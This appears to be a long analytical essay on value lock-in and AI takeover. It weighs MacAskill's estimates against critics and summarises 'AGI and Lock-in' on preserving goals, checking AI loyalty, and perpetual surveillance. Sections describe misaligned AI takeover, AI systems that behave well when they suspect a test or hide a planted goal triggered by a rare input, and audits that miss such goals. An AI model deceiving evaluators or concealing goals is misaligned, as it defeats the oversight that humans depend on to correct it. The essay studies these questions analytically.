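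Lifland's takeover estimate is nearly twelve times MacAskill's, and AI timelines account for only part of the gap. If we accept the inferred 33 percent chance that transformative AI arrives, MacAskill's 3 percent implies about a 9 percent chance of takeover if it does, compared with about 44 percent from Lifland's figures. Their estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 2.4 for the arrival of transformative AI and nearly five for takeover given its arrival. Lifland used a six-step calculation, and his main reason for pessimism is that controlling a system much more capable than oneself seems very hard.

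The forecasting group Samotsvety, of which Lifland is a member, later gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and an 81 percent chance of transformative AI. This gives his view some support, because he says the group chose most of its members for their forecasting records and reasonable comments rather than their opinions about AI. But the support is limited, because Lifland was one of the forecasters and a good record on questions that resolve within a few years is weak evidence of skill on a question about 2100.

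The stagnation figure matters to lock-in because AGI probably does not arrive in a stagnant century. Lifland's 80 percent for transformative AI leaves at most 20 percent for stagnation. If transformative AI does not arrive, he thinks stagnation has about a one in four chance, whereas MacAskill's numbers imply about one in two. Lifland expects that governments facing stagnation would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more researchers. He also suspects that economic statistics miss much of the recent progress in software. Five Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, gave stagnation a combined 5 percent, with individual answers from 1 to 10 percent.

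In a brief reply under the review, MacAskill praised it as constructive criticism but said he was too busy to engage fully, and he did not defend the figures. In other comments he explained that he had written chapters 2 to 7 mainly for people who considered it crazy to think anyone could improve the long-term future, and that ranking the threats would have taken further books. This is a fair answer to Lifland's complaint that MacAskill's priorities are hidden in an endnote, but it doesn't address whether 3 percent is too low.

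After talking to people who had read a draft of his review, Lifland also came to think that MacAskill's credences were closer to his "independent impressions" than to his all-things-considered views. An independent impression is what someone concludes from the arguments alone, before adjusting for disagreement from other informed people. If Lifland is right, MacAskill's all-things-considered credences in 2022 could have been higher or lower than the ones he published.

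Lifland praised the book's discussion of how people might entrench their values even with aligned AI, but he objected to its emphasis. The book discusses entrenchment by people before takeover by AI, although nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. MacAskill thought that a civilisation run by AI would still be a civilisation, and that how good or bad it would be is an open question. Lifland thought it at least 95 percent likely to be bad. If Lifland is right about both the timelines and the difficulty of alignment, lock-in this century is more probable than MacAskill allowed, and much more of that probability comes from AI systems whose goals nobody chose.

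### Has the book merged two processes?

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that *What We Owe the Future* uses "value lock-in" for two very different processes, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed about when AGI will arrive. In the first process, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating. In the second, many groups compete for a long time in a stable environment without any of them taking over, and the values that best help their holders survive and spread become the most common.

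MacAskill's chapter covers both conquest and how a culture can spread by attracting immigrants, coping better in a new environment or having more children. Spreading by having more children can be slow. His notes discuss projections of how far the populations of Nigeria, India and China will diverge by 2100, and even large shifts of that kind would fall well short of a world with one set of values. A takeover could happen much faster. The probability of lock-in this century should therefore depend heavily on which process one has in mind, and MacAskill's single figure doesn't separate them. AI might narrow the difference in speed, since AI systems can copy themselves far faster than families grow. But then the competition would be among AI systems and their owners, and the history of human cultures would be a poor guide to how long lock-in would take.

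Hanson also doubts that immortality would produce either a takeover or stable values. A world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, so living forever does not by itself give anyone control. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often shift. Software can last indefinitely, but its owners keep altering it, and it stops working as the systems around it change.

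The examples of firms and nations have limited force against MacAskill, because those organisations replace their members and each new generation brings its own views, which is the turnover that using AGI would be meant to avoid. The software example is harder to dismiss. Pong can still be played after half a century, but it doesn't have to learn anything or respond to new situations. An AGI that governed a civilisation would have to do both, while keeping its goals fixed as almost everything else about it changed. Exact copying shows that a goal can be stored without error, but not that a system that keeps learning will go on interpreting the goal in the same way.

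Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce a permanent takeover is the one associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. He is sceptical of such scenarios and says MacAskill seems far too confident that something like them will happen soon. MacAskill says slower transitions and groups of AI systems could also lead to a takeover, but Hanson complains that he does not try to show how. This criticism is reasonable, judging by the passages Hanson quotes from the chapter.

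However, Hanson overstates the book's confidence. He summarises MacAskill as saying that people will soon create AGI and that some organisation will likely use it to take over the world. In note 2.22, MacAskill gives faster-than-exponential growth only a 30 percent chance this century and lock-in a "greater than 10 percent" chance. Neither is a prediction that a sudden takeover is likely. A sceptic could still think 10 percent is too high, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Hanson attributes to MacAskill.

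Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill wants the world to keep its options open, and ideally to go through a "long reflection", a safe period of perhaps many centuries in which people would debate moral questions before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce such a pause, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in everyone's values, and he says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

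MacAskill does recognise a related difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He takes one example from Ord, who suggests that humanity might permanently commit to avoiding its own extinction but should, for now, commit to little else. MacAskill therefore accepts that preventing lock-in requires some lasting authority, but the paradox leaves open how to keep that authority from expanding, which is Hanson's concern. Hanson's objection also affects the probability of lock-in, because if governments took MacAskill's advice and Hanson were right about the consequences, efforts to prevent lock-in would make it more likely.

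Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but ruling for that long would still count as lock-in.

### Do values really harden with age?

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) identifies three contentious claims on which a key strain of the book's argument rests: that society is currently relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The third claim makes the book's historical episodes a reason to expect that today's society will also become rigid.

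MacAskill's clearest example is the US Constitution. Delegates wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in the first six years but only once in the last fifty. James Madison had proposed that last amendment in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992, after a student named Gregory Watson came across it while writing a college paper and campaigned for it. The Christian Bible followed a similar course. A Greek Bible from the fourth century includes two books, Barnabas and The Shepherd, that today's New Testament leaves out, and nobody now expects the list to change.

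But the Constitution fits this pattern less well over a longer period. Americans ratified no amendments between 1804 and 1865, then ratified three in five years after a civil war. The document became easy to change once the balance of power behind it broke. Slavery fits the pattern even worse. By the book's own account, it had existed since early agricultural civilisations, many of which enslaved 10 to 20 percent of their people, yet governments around the world abolished it within about two centuries. Religions have also given way after long dominance. Buddhism began to fade in Afghanistan after the Muslim conquest of the seventh century, and Islam had taken over the main cities by about 900.

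The examples also have a selection problem. Constitutions and scriptures that became rigid are the ones people still use, so they come to mind more easily than constitutions that were rewritten every few decades or sects whose teachings never settled. Testing whether values usually become rigid with age would require a sample that included the cases that did not, and MacAskill does not offer one.

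Schliesser's doubt therefore seems justified if "early plasticity, later rigidity" is meant as a general law of history. MacAskill needs only a weaker claim, that some values and institutions harden and that in the past something eventually broke them, such as a war, a foreign conquest or a new generation that disagreed with its parents. The case for lock-in this century then depends on whether AGI could prevent such events. The historical examples can't settle that, because none of those societies had anything like AGI.

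The claim that society is unusually plastic today faces a similar difficulty. MacAskill expects this plasticity to end soon mainly because of the prospect of AGI. Someone who gave AGI a low probability this century would have much less reason to think that the present is a brief period of openness, even if the Confucian example fits well. In a separate paper, MacAskill has argued against the view that this is the most influential time in history, though he thinks there is a very strong case that it is an enormously influential one.

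## How could AGI keep an institution's goals unchanged for millions of years?

Robin Hanson doubted that immortal software would keep stable values. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, addresses this problem in its middle sections. Its argument about storing a goal relies on something close to ordinary engineering, but its arguments about building AI systems that pursue the goal, and keeping them loyal as they learn, depend on unfinished research.

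### Storing a goal as a mind

A written rule is a poor way to preserve a complicated goal. We still have the Bible, but we can't ask its writers what they would have thought about technologies invented after their deaths, and the text isn't detailed enough for us to work it out.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that understands the goal. It might be a person's mind uploaded to a computer, or a newly designed AGI. Before the founders died, the AGI could discuss unusual cases with them at length, and the institution could keep a huge amount of data about the founders to help predict their views. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

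The stored goal could be to keep decisions democratic, to make sure people revere a particular religion, or to do whatever a certain group would have wanted. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in a footnote, since some values include an objection to being locked in and others call for decision-making methods that can't remain stable for long.

### Error correction by majority vote

A computer stores a mind as a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Radiation or a hardware fault can flip a bit. Because a bit has only two possible values, a machine can keep several copies of each one, compare them regularly, and reset any that disagree with the majority.

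Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of one bit and compares them once a year. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between comparisons. The institution loses the bit only if at least five copies flip in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance is about

126 × (1/1,000)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³

or 1.3 in 10 trillion. Over a billion yearly comparisons, the risk adds up to about 1 in 8,000. A single copy with no backup would probably flip within the first few thousand years.

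A whole mind needs more copies because it has far more bits. If it took up a petabyte (8 quadrillion bits), nine copies would leave about a trillion wrong bits after a billion years. With 21 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 0.3 percent. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk of error more than 250-fold.

These failure rates are invented, and real hardware is much more reliable. After Finnveden and colleagues posted the paper in October 2022, a reader asked how much extra storage a petabyte would need to survive a billion years. The reply used a published error rate for computer memory, about 1.5 bit flips per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed a daily majority vote among the copies.

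| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Roughly a million errors remain in the petabyte |
| 5 | 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Finnveden and colleagues added backups at five sites to protect against earthquakes and careless deletions. They assumed that each site had a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day and that the institution would replace a lost copy within a day, and calculated a 99.96 percent chance that at least one site would be working at all times. The institution would store 25 copies of everything in total. They wrote that using 96 percent of its storage for backups would leave a civilisation weaker than its rivals if every file needed this protection, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage.

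Similar methods protect calculations. A machine can perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. Longer calculations need more repetitions of each step, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a fault in the comparison program had a 1 in a million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, it would happen about a thousand times in a billion years, and adding copies would not help. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer. They would spread copies across the Earth so that only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all. The calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old machines.

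Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts the storage argument, at least for AI systems of roughly human ability. It adds that nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since the 2022 paper, so its agreement is not an independent test of the argument.

Error-correcting codes protect bits, but a system can go wrong while every bit stays correct. A critic made this point in a forum discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, after another participant suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. The critic said this attributed a "magical quality" to the codes. Finnveden and colleagues also recognize this limit, so they treat alignment and drift separately.

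### Why lock-in might need only an easier kind of alignment

Even perfectly preserved goals have no effect if the institution's staff ignore them. Human officials care about status, money and their own survival as well as the institution's goals, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine AGI systems doing all the work the institution needs to survive.

They call a system aligned if it is at least as good at achieving the goal as an exceptionally capable and motivated human, and if any harm it does is accidental. An aligned system might misjudge a harvest, but it would never try to bring down the institution. Because backups already protect the institution from most accidents, a staff of aligned systems would be very unlikely to destroy it.

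Finnveden and colleagues think newly designed AGI would allow more control than brain emulation and would probably arrive first. Emulating a person's brain would be the most direct way to give a machine that person's goals, but copies of a ruler might each want to be in charge, and they would tend to change their minds, as people do.

The authors cite several arguments that aligning such systems could be very difficult, but they think lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of the problem. Their case needs only human-level AI, so the founders would not have to align anything much smarter than themselves. A dominant institution could ban unaligned systems, so its own would not have to compete with them. It could then spend years studying how one system thinks, which a company racing its competitors would not have time to do. The system's values would also need to be only roughly right.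 Founders who expected every new generation to distort their ideals a little might rather make one imperfect handover to an AGI that would never need a successor.

The argument about competition works only after the institution has become dominant. A country that used AI to reach that position would have had to build those systems while it still had rivals, and make them loyal enough not to seize power for themselves. The slow, careful methods would come too late for that. A coalition of most of the world's powers could avoid the problem by agreeing to found the institution together, but then the argument depends on that agreement. The authors acknowledge that there may be no time to solve alignment after AGI is in wide use. In the forum discussion, they also said that their suggestions were not a plan for aligning AI under realistic time pressure, which "still seems like a hard problem".

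Accepting values that are only roughly right makes lock-in easier to achieve but more dangerous, because a small misunderstanding that a later generation might have corrected could last for millions of years.

### Why correct storage does not prevent drift

People's values change with hunger, age, pressure from others, and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think evolution favoured some of this flexibility because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers who understood how training shapes an AGI's goals could leave much of it out.

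Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but an AGI would still have to learn. Learning is part of the program, so it could change the AGI's goals without any computational error. If those goals are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, changing some of those habits might change the goals.

A goal can also change because the concepts it refers to change. Suppose an institution exists to preserve democracy, and most of its citizens are eventually digital minds that can make a million copies of themselves before an election. The institution still has the founders' exact words, "one person, one vote", in storage, but it is no longer obvious what they require. Researchers call the general problem an ontological crisis, in which a system's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer clearly refer to anything.

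### Consulting the original

Finnveden and colleagues would limit drift by giving the most authority to the systems that have changed least since the founding. In one arrangement, a few judges interpret the goal, and every other system tries to do what the judges want.

The institution would start each judge from its original stored state and tell it only what it needed to know about the case. The briefing could still distort its judgement, because a complicated case can be summarised in many ways. The institution could therefore start several copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them debate both the decision and the best way to brief further copies. A verdict that depended on which argument they heard first would be a sign of drift.

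It could also show a less-informed copy a faithful summary of what a better-informed copy had concluded. The institution would investigate if the less-informed copy was sure that the better-informed one had broken a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken. The authors note that a selective summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible, so the less-informed copy would need to be very confident before raising the alarm.

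Other systems would handle everyday work. The institution would only have to check that each one could predict what the judges would say and was motivated to obey, not that it shared the institution's whole complicated goal. The institution could test the predictions by asking the judges. A system that faced an unfamiliar situation would ask for instructions instead of guessing. The institution could reset these systems often to a thoroughly tested state. For work that required long experience, such as research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could approve each new design before anyone used it. For risky decisions, several similar systems would have to agree, much as some militaries require two people to launch a nuclear weapon.

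Finnveden and colleagues point out that resetting and testing human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also deserve moral consideration. But they want to know what founders could do, including unscrupulous ones.

Several checks work better together if they fail independently. Suppose that one system drifts dangerously each year and that each check misses 1 such case in 200. Three independent checks would all miss the same case only 1 time in 8 million, so the institution would have about an 88 percent chance of going a million years without a dangerous system getting past all three. If the checks were copies with the same blind spot, they would all miss the same 1 case in 200, and a dangerous system would get through about once every 200 years.

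Majority voting among copies of a mind assumes that their errors are independent, as the storage calculation did for memory chips, but the assumption is much less secure for minds. Cosmic rays strike nine memory chips separately, whereas nine copies of a mind that hear the same misleading argument may well all believe it. Finnveden and colleagues say majority votes remove drift that is "effectively random", and they rely on other methods for systematic drift.

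Resetting has a similar limitation, because it also restores any flaw that the founders failed to notice in the original system. If the original judge was secretly disloyal or misunderstood the goal, every new copy would have the same flaw. The defences against drift therefore depend on the founders having checked the original properly.

Formation Research proposes restarting AI systems to end a lock-in rather than preserve it. It reasons that a restarted ruler would lose control for a time, or find that the world had moved on from its old goals, giving others a chance to act. This might work against a single AI that ran everything. But an institution that restarted its systems one at a time, and briefed each one afterwards, would keep both its goals and its power.

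### Refusing to think about some questions

Sometimes the copies might keep disagreeing, or every copy that heard a certain argument might reject the institution's principles. An institution that feared drift could then stop its systems from considering the argument. If it had to decide, it could choose an option that was safe but not the best. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or stop technological and social change altogether. Finnveden and colleagues say that even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody was allowed to examine it closely.

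A commenter on the forum doubted that any filter could be reliable enough. The commenter imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems proposes a design that seems to produce happiness more efficiently. The argument for it exploits a flaw in how all the systems reason, so every copy agrees, and the new design produces something else even though no stored value has changed.

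Finnveden and colleagues broadly agreed that civilisations that kept thinking about their values would face this uncertainty. A civilisation could avoid it by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few improving technology, and none doing anything that resembled ethics or philosophy, though they said this seemed like a bad idea. The commenter replied that developing technology often requires answering philosophical questions, such as how to use a new invention safely. The commenter also thought that how much value lock-in would lose mattered more than whether it was feasible, since a method that lost 99 percent of the future's potential value would hardly be attractive.

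These replies support the claim that lock-in is feasible, but its most secure version requires an institution to stop changing, which would avoid most causes of drift. An institution that wants to keep its values while continuing to grow, invent things and ask hard questions would have to rely on the judges, supervisors and votes. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to eliminate, but they admit that they can't identify and rule out every source.

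### What if reflection leads everyone to the same place?

Finnveden and colleagues also concede that institutions that keep studying philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever goals they started with.

Institutions could converge on similar goals if there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover and act on. They could also converge if an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds is correct. A large enough universe may contain many distant agents who reason as you do. Your decision to cooperate would be evidence that they cooperate too, which might give you a reason to act partly on their values even though you could never meet. Institutions that accepted this reasoning might all adopt a similar compromise.

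In either case, institutions that kept reflecting could not lock in many different sets of values. The range of possible lock-ins would come from institutions that refused to reflect. The values that reflective institutions reached might still last for trillions of years, but they would hardly count as locked in under the paper's definition if they would have emerged no matter what happened earlier.

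Convergence would therefore make lock-in less likely without making civilisation less stable. A larger share of the remaining lock-ins would also come from founders who did not want anyone to examine their ideas. The paper gives no probability of convergence, so a reader who thinks it likely has reason to hesitate before applying the paper's feasibility claim to open-minded institutions.

### Would cleanly separated goals make the institution unnecessary?

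A different commenter asked why anyone would need judges, resets and supervisors at all. If engineers could keep an AGI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit mathematical function that scored possible outcomes, the AGI could learn anything without changing its goals. Value lock-in would then be the default unless the goals themselves included some uncertainty or a willingness to accept correction.

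Finnveden and colleagues accepted most of this. If an AGI's values were stored in a separate file, founders could preserve them by copying the file and using error correction, and the paper's section on drift would be mostly irrelevant. They had mainly been thinking of systems whose values are mixed with everything else they learn. The alignment problem and outside threats would remain in both cases.

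The objection therefore makes lock-in look easier by removing an obstacle. But a separate file would solve less than this exchange suggests. If the file contained the goal of increasing human welfare, the AGI would still need to decide what counted as human and as welfare, and it would learn about both outside the file. The paper describes this as especially difficult. A function written in terms that could never change meaning would avoid this problem, but nobody has shown how to define "democracy" or "reverence" that way.

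Today's large AI models look more like the mixed case. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, which adjusts its numerical parameters, and then study how it behaves. They don't write its goals into a separate file.

### Can anyone verify an AI system's loyalty?

Almost every step above requires a way to tell whether an AI system is loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing each system in simulated situations, with extra tests for emergencies, such as when a system sees suspicious behaviour that it should report.

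A disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that testers at least as capable as the system would notice the same clues and could remove them. But some situations are easy to recognise and almost impossible to fake. For example, a system might plan to rebel only after seeing the factors of a particular enormous number, which no tester could calculate. To deal with such cases, the institution could supervise the system whenever it received a kind of input that nobody had been able to test, or examine the system's internal workings.

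This examination might show why a system behaved well. Trying to work out whether it was in a test would be a warning sign. Testers might also change its beliefs directly to see what it did when convinced that a situation was real. They could hold thousands of conversations with copies of it while monitoring its internal activity for signs of dishonesty.

Research since 2022 shows that AI models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.0. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

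The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would wonder about it unprompted, but Li and colleagues also describe evidence that some do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered whether it was being evaluated in up to a third of certain runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are lower bounds, because models may recognise tests without mentioning it.

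A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies linking models' statements that they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also describes experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness they measure.

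These findings weaken the case for relying on behavioural tests alone, but give some support to the methods Finnveden and colleagues proposed. A model that can spot an unconvincing test can help testers write a better one, and *EvalDetectBench* measures how easily models recognise each benchmark. The experiments on internal representations are an early, crude version of changing what a system believes about its situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for every model. That is much better than chance, but the classifier would still make many mistakes.

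Detecting a model's hidden goal is harder than detecting that it knows it is being tested. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked separate teams to discover it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each version and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was correct.

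| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied passages for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

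Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often failed to help the auditor even when they produced useful evidence on their own, because the auditor sometimes didn't use them or couldn't separate the evidence from the noise.

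It is unclear how well these success rates would carry over to goals that nobody planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that the way researchers plant a behaviour can damage a model and change how well auditing tools seem to work. When they re-examined 19 published test models, one common tool for reading internal activity tended to do better on the models that kept more of their general knowledge. Some training methods also left obvious traces that would make a hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Audits of planted behaviours could therefore understate or overstate how well a tool would work on a system that became disloyal by accident.

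Finnveden and colleagues argued that, by the time AGI exists, many copies of it could examine a large network piece by piece, though they did not claim that current methods would be good enough. Using numbers they describe as made up, they estimated that the cost of having a human-level model analyse all its own parameters would be within a couple of orders of magnitude of its training cost. They thought it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI if it chose its systems partly for being easy to interpret and was willing to pay a great deal.

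The audits from 2026 were far cheaper than that and used models not designed to be easy to interpret, so they do not refute the claim. They do show how much has to improve before founders could trust a clean result. Suppose founders planned to have copies of one system guard their values for the next million years, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that it had a hidden goal. If an audit found hidden goals 58 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower their estimate only to about 4 percent.

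## Could such an institution survive disasters, revolts and rivals?

An institution whose AI systems stayed loyal could still fall to an asteroid, an uprising or a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think it could survive all of these if it started with uncontested military and economic power, could make any number of AI systems that stayed loyal, and tried to keep its power for as long as possible. They call such an institution dominant.

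They assume the institution's AI systems are loyal, which takes for granted that it has solved alignment and drift. They also assume its power is uncontested, which leaves out the struggle to gain it. The remaining question is whether an institution that began with every advantage could lose power.

### Why only global disasters matter

With copies of everything important spread across the Earth, the institution would have only global disasters to fear.

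Over a million years, even rare global natural disasters could threaten an institution's survival. The paper uses Ord's estimate that the natural risk to humanity is about 1 in 10,000 per century. An institution that faced the same constant risk would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries), and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving a million years, it would have to be about a hundred times safer than humanity is.

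Finnveden and colleagues think machines could be much safer than people in these disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or several years' worth of stored energy. Natural pandemics wouldn't affect them, and the institution wouldn't need people to keep it running.

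Biological viruses evolve through copying errors, which error correction would almost eliminate in AI systems, so a machine equivalent of a pandemic would be unlikely to arise that way. AI systems would still come to differ as they had different experiences, and the institution would rely on testing and frequent resets to catch any fault that started to spread. Its security forces would have to deal with viruses that people wrote on purpose.

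A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface, which no stockpile would survive. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids are far rarer, and an advanced civilisation could probably deflect them.

This argument covers natural disasters that threaten people, but Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss dangers to machines, such as solar storms that damage power grids. Spare equipment in protected stores would probably be enough, but the institution would need its hundredfold margin against these dangers too.

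The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years and consume the planet in seven to eight billion. An institution would have to move to other stars to last longer. The surest way to prevent drift is to stop all change, but an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never be able to leave.

An institution able to leave Earth could stay within a few solar systems close enough for messages between them to take only a few years. If it spread across many galaxies, its colonies could no longer consult one another, but each could carry an exact copy of the original goal. If colonies later met and had developed different ways of pursuing that goal, they could settle their differences by a procedure the founders had stored in advance.

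### How loyal workers would change a revolt

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful rebellion. In one, the regime's essential supporters, such as the army, join the rebels or stand aside. In the other, the rebels win even though those supporters resist them.

Loyal AGI systems would prevent revolts by the institution's own supporters by replacing them in commanding the military, gathering intelligence, producing energy and running the administration. "AGI and Lock-in" finds no fundamental barrier to running a world government this way, given that China already governs close to a fifth of the world's people.

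If the institution no longer depended on people's help, they could not harm it through strikes, desertion or tax refusal. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for attacks.

Finnveden and colleagues note that the institution could in principle kill everyone and replace them with loyal AI systems, but say this goes far beyond what stability would require. A less extreme option, which they also consider excessive, is to assign a loyal AGI to watch each person all the time. By their definition of AGI, this would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around.

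The institution would find other AI systems harder to monitor than people, because its loyal AI might not understand what a more capable system was planning. So it would need to have the most advanced AI, perhaps by banning anything better.

The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot would probably need many steps, and they could catch it at any of them. Suppose 8,000 people a year, one in every million, each begin a ten-step plot.

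| Chance that a watcher misses any one step | Plots that reach the end unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | About 8 a year |
| 1 in 10 | About 0.8 in a million years |
| 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in a billion years |

These numbers are invented and, like the earlier ones for checks on drift, rest on the assumption that one miss doesn't make another more likely. The institution could learn from failed plots, but a plot that exploited a blind spot shared by every watcher might succeed the first time.

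Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could make itself impossible to overthrow and still let people change it by voting. In that case, loyal AI systems would protect the voting system, and whether anything else was locked in would depend on how predictable the voters were.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of a watcher from the price of computing. In 2022, Amazon rented out eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for about $10 an hour. Together the chips could do 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is probably as many as a human brain does or more, according to the paper. ITPro's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning* gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for Amazon's machine, near the lower end of that range.

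The paper doesn't calculate the total, but it follows from these figures:

$10 × 24 hours × 365 days = $87,600 a year for each person

$87,600 × 8 billion people ≈ $700 trillion a year

That is about seven times the world's economic output in 2022. The system would also need 64 billion chips, but the chips available at the time could run only a few million such watchers.

The authors expect the price to fall. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of roughly 6 to 300 per decade, though they note that today's kind of hardware is approaching physical limits. The two ends of that range give very different results when applied to the 2022 price.

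| Year | If prices fall 6-fold per decade | If prices fall 300-fold per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $87,600 per person, $700 trillion in total | The same |
| 2032 | $14,600 per person, $117 trillion in total | $292 per person, $2.3 trillion in total |
| 2042 | $2,400 per person, $19 trillion in total | About $1 per person, $8 billion in total |

If prices had stayed on this path, the same computing power would have cost about $1 to $5 an hour by 2026. But AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the same eight-chip machine at $11.80 an hour that year. Cloudchipr's *p4d.24xlarge* lists rates from $9.37 an hour with a three-year commitment to $21.96 with no commitment.

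Newer chips are a better comparison because they do more calculations per dollar. Nvidia's H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so about two and a half H100s could replace the eight A100s. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour per chip in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Brain-scale computing would therefore cost about $7 to $9 an hour, and watching everyone would still cost $480 trillion to $620 trillion a year.

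Scarcity explains at least some of this. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* show that even the old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of 2026. The shortage may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later described a sudden surplus.

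Purchase prices fit the paper's range better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the price of computing would fall by a factor of about 54 in a decade, and the 2022 bill would fall to about $13 trillion after ten years and $240 billion after twenty. But three years is a short period from which to project two decades, and Epoch AI found that nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

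An institution that controlled the world's chip factories would not have to pay scarcity prices, so the purchase trend is probably the better guide to its costs. Better software could cut them further. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. Benchmarks don't measure how well a system could guard a suspicious person around the clock, but the result suggests that chip prices alone may overstate the future cost of a watcher.

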